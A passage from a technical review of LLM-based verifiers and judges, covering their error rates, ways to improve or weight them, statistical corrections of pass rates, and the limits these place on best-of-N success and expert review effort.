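Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger commercial models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. Human experts confirmed that it found real mistakes in all 11, though the main conclusions still held after corrections. A mistake can therefore be worth reporting even if the result is right, and a judge that must accept or reject a whole paper needs a rule for such cases.

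In another case, OSVerify found a mistake in an earlier version of a paper that proves the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed it. OSVerify also served as the judge for an AI agent that proved three open statements related to the Langlands program, which connects number theory with other areas of mathematics. Experts later confirmed the proofs.

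These cases show that the method can find errors that matter to mathematicians. They don't establish its error rates, because Nie and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the experts had to dismiss. All 11 preprints contained mistakes, so the cases also can't show how often OSVerify would wrongly object to a paper with no mistakes.

### Rewriting the proof before checking it

The parts into which these methods split a proof still depend on definitions and assumptions elsewhere in it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) has a model first rewrite the proof as a set of modules, each containing its assumptions, its conclusion and an argument in ordinary language. The model then checks each module separately, taking the results it relies on as given. A last step determines which reported errors are serious.

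In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set couldn't contain both a number d and its negative. A later lemma used this to conclude that all nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which doesn't follow, since the set could contain 2 and −3. The rewritten version put the early result next to the faulty argument, and the judge caught the error.

On 16 research-level proofs in which referees had identified 24 errors, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors with this method and 54% when it read the proofs directly. About 77% of its reports were correct in both cases. Further runs raised the share found with this method to 71% but hardly changed the share found by direct reading. Changing the question therefore seems to have again reduced the share of errors that repeated runs miss, but the initial difference was only about three errors.

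GPT-5.4 mini still missed about 40% of the known errors in 100 research papers after eight runs, with or without the rewriting. A model might also repair or distort the argument as it rewrites it. Barkallah and colleagues also compare the two versions, and results got worse without this step.

The approach also combines well with OSVerify. Nie and colleagues applied it to Hard2Verify with gpt-oss-120b and found that it rejected 89.6% of wrong solutions at the 5% limit. Adding a separate validator raised this to 94.4%.

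### Judges from other model families

A developer can ask a different model to judge the answer instead of changing the question. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that judges from other model families helped more than judges from the generator's own family, and that self-checking helped least.

Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Training for reasoning strengthened this pattern in the Qwen models. One possible reason is that newer models already check their work while solving, so a second check by the same model may add little. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

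The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of using a verifier from a different model family. A strong model that judges itself is checking a strong generator's answers, while the cross-family average includes many weaker generators. Weak generators make more obvious mistakes and leave more room for improvement, so some of the extra benefit would appear even if family made no difference.

A judge from another model family can reduce the errors that remain after majority voting, because it may reject a mistake that the generator's own family always accepts. But Grayzel's three judges came from different developers and still accepted many of the same wrong proofs.

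### Giving better judges more weight

In an ordinary vote, several poor judges can outvote a good one. Weaver, the project whose verdicts Iyengar analysed, tries to prevent this by estimating how reliable each judge is. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Weaver combines 33 judges and reward models (models trained to score answers) with almost no access to the correct answers.

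Weaver turns each score into a yes-or-no vote and drops the least useful judges. It then estimates the error rates of the others from how often they agree. If p is the share of answers that are correct, judges 1 and 2 should both accept an answer with probability

p × TPR₁ × TPR₂ + (1 − p) × FPR₁ × FPR₂

Weaver estimates p from a few labelled questions, sets up an equation like this for every pair of judges, and finds the error rates that best fit the observed votes. It then gives more weight to the votes of judges with lower estimated error rates.

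The formula assumes that judges make independent errors, so its estimates can be wrong when judges share mistakes. Suppose that half of all answers are correct and that two judges each accept 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, both accept 45% of all answers. If they share mistakes and both accept 20% of the wrong answers instead of 9%, they both accept 50.5% of all answers. Fitting the formula to these votes gives a true-positive rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 22%, which makes both judges look better than they are.

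Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question and used Weaver to pick one. Across four benchmarks, the chosen answer was correct 87.7% of the time, compared with 68.4% for the model's first answer and 91.9% for a perfect judge. Choosing by a simple average of ten highly rated reward models gave 69.1%. On the Diamond subset of the GPQA science questions, that average gave 41.3%, slightly below the first answer's 42.9%, while Weaver gave 72.1%.

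Weighting worked much less well in Iyengar's GPQA data, which came from an older Llama model and a larger set of questions, and in Kohli's nine-judge panel.

Weighting the judges can lower a vote's error floor when poor judges outvote good ones, but it can't fix a mistake that the good judges share. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional judge helped less, because judges tend to be wrong in the same way on hard questions. Their main results measure how well Weaver picks one answer from 100, not how many wrong answers it would accept if it judged each separately.

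### Graded scores instead of yes or no

A yes-or-no vote also hides how confident the judge is. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) ask a judge model to score two attempts at a task, then average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of taking only the most likely score. Suppose the judge gives one attempt a 60% chance of scoring 5 and a 40% chance of scoring 4, and the other a 90% chance of 5 and a 10% chance of 4. The most likely score is 5 for both, but the averages are 4.6 and 4.9.

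In one test, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its results. One attempt compared the new query's results with the original's on the real database, while the other skipped this check and was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the pair 100 times. With whole scores from 1 to 5, it scored the correct attempt higher 12 times and tied the two 88 times. Settling the ties by coin toss would have given about 56 correct choices. Averaging the five possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each, produced 69 correct choices and 31 wrong ones. A 20-level scale raised the number of correct choices to 77. Both results were better than tossing a coin for the ties, so the probabilities contained useful information.

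On a wider set of command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, one graded score was about as accurate as the average of 16 whole-number scores. Averaging 16 graded scores raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. Kwok and colleagues explain that repeated scoring reduces random variation but leaves the judge's bias unchanged. Graded scores can separate two candidates that would both get a yes on every call, so they may slightly reduce the error that remains after many calls. Mainly, though, they estimate the judge's judgment better with fewer calls.

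Kwok and colleagues also asked separately whether an attempt met all the requirements, whether its output was right and whether the logs showed any errors. Each question alone gave an accuracy of 75% to 76%, and averaging the three scores gave 78.3%. They combined the separate questions with repeated graded scores to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each Terminal-Bench task. This raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%, while a perfect judge would have reached 92.1%.

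## Measuring a judge and trusting it on hard problems

Developers usually choose a judge by its error rates on an existing set of candidates. They then use it on new candidates, often from a newer generator and for harder problems whose answers nobody knows. The judge's error rates can be very different on the new candidates, even if the judge hasn't changed.

### Fixed tests accept more wrong programs from better models

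Unit tests run a program on set inputs and compare its output with the expected one. HumanEval has 164 short programming tasks, each with a limited number of tests. HumanEval+ adds many more tests, so researchers can treat the original tests as the judge and the larger set as the answer key. Iyengar did this for programs written by 17 models. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong programs that the original tests accepted, was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. More accurate models tended to have higher false-positive rates, with a rank correlation of 0.97. On MBPP+, another set of short tasks, the correlation was 0.95 across ten models.

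A weak model's wrong programs probably fail on ordinary inputs, while a strong model's remaining mistakes tend to involve unusual ones. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined ten programs that passed the original tests but failed the added ones. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. This mistake passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Another program failed on an empty list, and another was too slow on large inputs. The mix of tasks may also matter, because a strong model solves most tasks completely, and its few wrong programs may come largely from tasks with a special case that the original tests leave out.

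Iyengar describes his result as a replication of an earlier one by Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured different things. Stroebl and colleagues calculated the share of passing programs that were wrong, which is one minus precision, and found that it was higher for weaker models. Both results can hold because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs, so even if the tests accept a larger share of them, a smaller share of its passing programs can be wrong. Suppose a weak model and a strong model each write 1,000 programs. If the weak model gets 10% right and the tests accept 5% of its wrong programs, 100 correct and 45 wrong programs pass, so 31% of the passing programs are wrong. If the strong model gets 90% right and the tests accept 30% of its wrong programs, 900 correct and 30 wrong programs pass, so only 3% of the passing programs are wrong.

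If a judge gives scores, setting a separate passing score for each generator can partly correct its tendency to accept more wrong answers from stronger generators. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored answers to MATH-500 problems from Llama-3.1-8B and the stronger Llama-3.1-70B. With the same passing score for both generators, 16 of the 19 accepted a larger share of the stronger model's wrong answers than of the weaker model's. He then set each generator's passing score so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these scores, only 9 of the 19 accepted a larger share of the stronger model's wrong answers, about what chance would produce. The reward models had given the stronger model higher scores for both correct and wrong answers.

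Unit tests have no passing score to adjust, but a developer can create one for a language-model judge by asking it about each answer several times and choosing how many acceptances to require. Resetting that threshold for a new generator requires a set of the generator's answers that someone has already marked as correct. Iyengar compared only two models from one family on one benchmark, and it is unclear whether a new threshold would help with the much larger gap between generators that Zhou and colleagues found for the judge Qwen2.5-72B.

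### Correcting an observed pass rate

Many benchmarks use a judge to grade a model and report the share of answers it accepts. This share mixes the model's accuracy with the judge's errors:

observed pass rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × FPR

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If it accepts 40% of a model's answers, the model's true accuracy is (40 − 30) / (90 − 30), or about 17%. This judge overstates the accuracy of models that are right less than 75% of the time and understates it for models above 75%.

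The correction is accurate only if the error rates used in it are accurate. If the judge's false-positive rate on this model's answers is actually 38%, the true rate is (40 − 38) / (90 − 38), or about 4%. A stronger generator could easily raise the false-positive rate by that much.

Even if the rates carry over perfectly, someone has to estimate them from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. With 100 correct and 100 wrong labelled answers, and unlimited new answers for the judge to grade, the 95% confidence interval in this example runs from about 2% to 28%. Reducing the margin of error to 5 percentage points takes about 800 labels, even with the best split between correct and wrong answers. An expert could reach the same margin without the judge by grading a random sample of about 210 new answers.

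This judge is therefore worse than no judge for estimating the pass rate, because correcting its errors takes more labels than its verdicts save. If a judge's true-positive and true-negative rates are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected judge can beat human grading with the same number of labels, and then only for models whose accuracy is near 50%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot replies, and none was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier comparison.

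### When the correction makes a comparison worse

Lee and colleagues prove that the correction still works when the share of correct answers differs between the new answers and the labelled set, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. A developer who assumes they do can measure the judge once and reuse the rates for every new model.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested this shortcut by comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. Both judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, were much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, which is also the VerifierBench score. Mistral Large scored 38 out of 100 on Qwen's answers and 9 on Gemma 3's.

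| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology (true lead: 4.8 points) | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 (from −63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (from −64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | 14.9 (from 5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (from 4.2 to 22.4) |

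The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with shared error rates at least roughly doubled the mistake. The 95% confidence intervals for the shared correction lay entirely below zero, so a reader could have wrongly concluded that Qwen was better. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but made the intervals too wide to be useful. The trouble arises because the correction divides by TPR − FPR. When that difference is 0.1, a one-point error in the numerator becomes a ten-point error in the result.

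PPI++ avoids this division. People label a sample of the model's own answers, and the judge grades both that sample and a much larger set:

estimate = people's pass rate on the sample + w × (judge's pass rate on the large set − judge's pass rate on the sample)

If people pass 18% of the sample, and the judge passes 42% of the sample and 40% of the large set, the estimate is 16% with a weight of w = 1 and 18% with w = 0. The method chooses the weight that gives the most stable estimate, so a poor judge gets a weight near zero and the result depends almost entirely on the human labels. In biology, the method correctly found that Gemma was ahead but overestimated its lead.

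Comparing the judge's quality on the two models would have given a warning in biology, but this check can miss problems. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in judge quality could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats the check as a warning signal, and passing it doesn't prove that sharing error rates is safe.

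*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach that includes both error rates in the estimate and lets them differ between groups of outputs. The outputs could in principle be grouped by generator or difficulty, but each group would then need its own labels.

### How many human labels a judge can replace

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that no unbiased method of measuring a model can use a judge to reduce the number of human labels by more than half if the judge agrees with the correct grades no more often than the model answers correctly. This condition usually holds when a developer tests a new model that is better than every available judge.

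The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the correct grades. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, each human label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. A judge can agree with the correct grades very often and still have a low correlation with them. Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right, and a judge accepts 94.4% of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones. The judge agrees with the correct grades 90% of the time, but so would one that accepted everything. Here ρ² is about 0.2, so 100 human labels with the judge are worth about 125 without it. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed one half under their condition, which gives the factor of two.

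On real data the savings were usually smaller. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor for several judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot replies. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little. The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than the task, as with Sudoku, so the savings there could be far larger.

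High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of models either. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Model A gets the same 80 right plus five more, and model B gets them right plus ten more. If the judge's answers are used as the key, each model loses a point for every extra correct answer, so A scores 95 and B, the better model, scores 90. Dorner and colleagues show that without further assumptions, a judge with 90% agreement can reliably rank only models that differ by more than 20 percentage points.

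The theorem about halving the labels assumes that the model is right at least half the time, so it doesn't cover very hard problems. The correlation formula still applies there, and it shows that the judge saves even fewer labels. If 2% of candidates are correct and the judge accepts 90% of correct candidates and 25% of wrong ones, ρ² is about 0.04. A random sample of 100 human labels combined with this judge is about as informative as 104 human labels without it. The judge can still save experts a lot of reading, but it barely helps to measure how often the generator succeeds.

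### Errors in the labels

All these methods treat human labels as correct. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* reviewed olympiad proofs that human graders had given full marks but a model had rejected under progressive checking.

| Model | Rejections reviewed | Real, critical error | Minor error | No real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
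| GPT-5 mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Eight of Gemini 3 Pro's ten apparent false negatives were mistakes by the graders. Such mistakes inflate a good judge's measured false-negative rate more than a poor one's. If a judge rejects ten of 100 proofs that received full marks, its false-negative rate appears to be 10%. If eight of those ten proofs are actually wrong, the judge has rejected two of 92 correct proofs, or about 2%. For Qwen3-30B, the same kind of review would barely change the rate. The minor errors are harder to count, because rejecting a proof for one is a false negative under a lenient standard of proof but correct under a strict one.

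Reviewing only the rejections can also make a judge look too good. Some of the full-mark proofs the judge accepted may contain errors that both it and the graders missed, and experts would find these false positives only by rereading accepted proofs too. A fair check would give experts a mix of accepted and rejected proofs without telling them the judge's verdicts.

### Verdicts that don't repeat

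Changes between runs can also distort a comparison. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) describes a system that grades the quality of formal proofs that Lean has already accepted as correct, using criteria such as clear structure and good use of existing theorems. Caldwell collected 218 theorems and definitions from proposed additions to Mathlib, each with an early version that reviewers sent back and a later version that they accepted. A judge model scored the two versions separately and was counted as right if it gave the accepted version the higher score. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, was right 80.8% of the time, and the weakest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was right 63.5% of the time.

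When Caldwell reran a judge on the same items, between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts changed. If a fair coin decided each verdict, half would change. In one experiment, he tested whether a change to the system made a difference. One run gave a p-value of 0.34, which is no evidence of an effect, and another gave 0.006, which most researchers would report as a clear finding.

Verdicts on quality probably change more easily than verdicts on correctness, because two versions of a proof often have close scores, and a small shift in either can reverse their order. The same problem arises whenever we compare two judges with similar error rates. A confidence interval from a single run usually accounts for the choice of test items but not for variation between runs.

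### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge can also get credit for rejecting a wrong solution when the error it names isn't there. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, most of them with expert notes on what was wrong. They tested whether models could give the right verdict and whether they could name the right flaw.

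On graduate-level science questions, the best model named the first error in 69.1% of the flawed solutions. Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement about which error comes first. Even with the correct solution alongside the flawed one, o3 matched the experts' notes only 78.5% of the time. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from correct ones but clearly worse at naming the flaw, a difference that would not show up if only the verdicts were scored.

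Reading the judge's explanation doesn't reliably solve this. One test used arguments about computer programs that reached the right verdict but misidentified the program's errors. The best model found the flaw in the argument in 40.1% of cases, and human programmers in 26.4%. The exact figures are uncertain because the experts often disagreed on these items and a Claude model decided whether two descriptions matched. Even so, a bad argument for a true conclusion seems especially hard to catch.

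Baseless objections can hide a decline in a judge's ability to find errors. Suppose a judge finds the real error in 60% of wrong proofs and also raises a baseless objection to 20% of all proofs, whether or not they contain an error. It rejects 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 68% of wrong proofs. On harder problems, it finds the real error only 30% of the time but raises baseless objections 60% of the time, so it rejects 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 72% of wrong proofs. Its false-positive rate falls from 32% to 28% even though it finds half as many errors. The decline is visible only in the false-negative rate, which rises from 20% to 60%. This could partly explain why false-positive rates show no steady trend with difficulty in some tests, though nobody seems to have measured it.

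### The ceiling on success

Developers often use a judge on hard problems to pick one answer from many attempts. If each candidate is correct with probability p, the judge accepts a candidate with probability

s = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

The system generates N candidates and submits one of the accepted ones at random. At least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N, and the one it submits is then correct with a probability equal to the judge's precision, p × TPR / s. Iyengar multiplies the two:

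success = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so more candidates can't raise success above the precision.

On a hypothetical problem, 2% of candidates are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of those. Majority voting has lowered the judge's false-positive rate to a floor of 25%, as in the earlier example with two groups of wrong candidates. Then s = 0.263, and the ceiling is 0.018 / 0.263, or 6.8%.

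| Candidates | At least one is correct | The system submits a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 6.8% |

With 100 candidates, the system almost certainly submits a wrong answer, even though the generator has almost certainly solved the problem. Even unlimited votes make little difference to the ceiling. With a single-call false-positive rate of 30% and the same true-positive rate, it would be 5.8%. To raise the ceiling to 50%, the false-positive rate would have to fall below 2%.

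A ceiling calculated from an average pass rate can be too optimistic. Suppose a generator always solves two problems out of 100 and never solves the other 98. Its average pass rate is also 2%. With enough candidates, the system submits two correct answers and 98 wrong ones, so its success rate is 2%, well below 6.8%. The difficulty of real problems often varies in this way. In Iyengar's data, 27% of Llama-3-8B's attempts on 128 MATH problems were correct. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 96% of them at least once. Ten attempts actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

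Systems that submit the highest-scoring candidate have a different accuracy ceiling, which depends on the fraction of the very highest-scoring candidates that are correct. This fraction can be higher or lower than the precision among all accepted candidates. As the number of candidates grows, they are also more likely to include a wrong answer that the judge happens to rate very highly.

### When to stop trying

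Stroebl and colleagues tested this ceiling with the HumanEval tests as the judge. Several weak models couldn't match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited attempts, because their programs that passed the tests were less likely to be correct than a single attempt by GPT-4o.

They also penalized wrong answers. A correct program earned one point, a wrong one lost a set number of points, and submitting nothing scored zero. When the penalty was four points, none of the four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they tested should have made more than five attempts at a task, even if generating them was free. If the penalty was high enough, the best choice was to make no attempts.

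It may seem odd that more free attempts could do harm, since each one is no worse than the last. The reason is that tasks differ. The easy ones produce a passing program within a few attempts. If ten attempts have all failed, the task is probably hard, and a program that finally passes is more likely to have slipped through the tests. Submitting it makes sense only if its chance of being correct is above

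cost / (cost + benefit)

which is 80% when a wrong answer costs four times what a correct one earns. At the 6.8% ceiling in the example, submitting an answer makes sense only if a wrong one costs less than about a fourteenth of what a correct one earns.

A judge can also lower the success rate when there are too few attempts. In Iyengar's data on software fixes, an AI agent solved 32.5% of the reported problems with one attempt each. Discarding every fix that the judge rated below 0.5 cut this to 25.1%, because some of the discarded fixes were correct and there were no other attempts to replace them. His planning method uses no judge for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. This advice assumes that a wrong fix does no harm beyond the missed success.

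### How much experts still have to read

The same judge looks much better if an expert reads everything it accepts. The number of reviews per valid solution is one divided by precision, which Nie and colleagues write as

1 + ((1 − p) × FPR) / (p × TPR)

In the example, the expert reads about 15 candidates (1 + 0.245 / 0.018) for each correct one, compared with 50 without the judge. The judge removes about 70% of the reading per correct solution but also rejects 10% of the correct solutions. A judge that is far too unreliable to decide on its own can therefore be a useful filter.

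When correct candidates are rare, the expert reads about FPR / (p × TPR) candidates for each valid solution, so halving p roughly doubles the number of reviews. If only 0.2% of candidates are correct, the expert reads about 140 for each valid solution. That is far fewer than the 500 needed without the judge, but it may be more than anyone is willing to read.

The formula can also be used to convert the measured differences between methods into expert time. Suppose 2% of candidates are correct and each method wrongly rejects 5% of the correct ones. If each method rejects wrong solutions at the rate it did on FirstProof-Eval, an expert would read about 34 candidates per valid solution with voting, 23 with OSVerify and 20 with OSVerify's trained validator. These figures assume that the rejection rates carry over to another generator and other problems.

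### What a judge evaluation should report

An evaluation should give the false-positive and false-negative rates separately, because people who use the judge need both to calculate precision for their own candidates. It should also break them down by generator and problem difficulty. One average over all problems can mislead even when it is accurate. Iyengar's forecast from average error rates was about twice the real gain from extra votes on GPQA. A forecast using each problem's own rates from a labelled pilot set came within 0.2 points of the real gain.

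Measuring a judge meant for hard problems requires many wrong candidates. A judge that accepts none of 100 wrong candidates could still have a false-positive rate as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If 2% of new candidates are correct, a 3% rate means a precision of only about 38%. Showing that the rate is below 0.2%, which would give a precision of about 90%, takes around 1,500 wrong candidates with no false acceptances. The wrong candidates should come from many problems, since 100 attempts at the same problem may all contain the same mistake.

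Each candidate should get at least two fresh calls to the judge, and preferably more, to show how much it might help to add votes. Fiedler adds that confidence intervals should state which kinds of variation they cover, such as the choice of problems, the human labels or repeated runs of the judge. If the judge's quality is low or differs between generators, he recommends making a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

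Experts can measure a judge's precision on unsolved problems by reading the solutions it accepts, as mathematicians did with Aletheia's solutions to Erdős problems. The false-negative rate is much harder to measure. In the 2% example, a judge that reads 1,000 candidates rejects 737 of them, two of which are correct. An expert who reads 100 of the rejected candidates at random has about a 25% chance of finding at least one of the correct ones.
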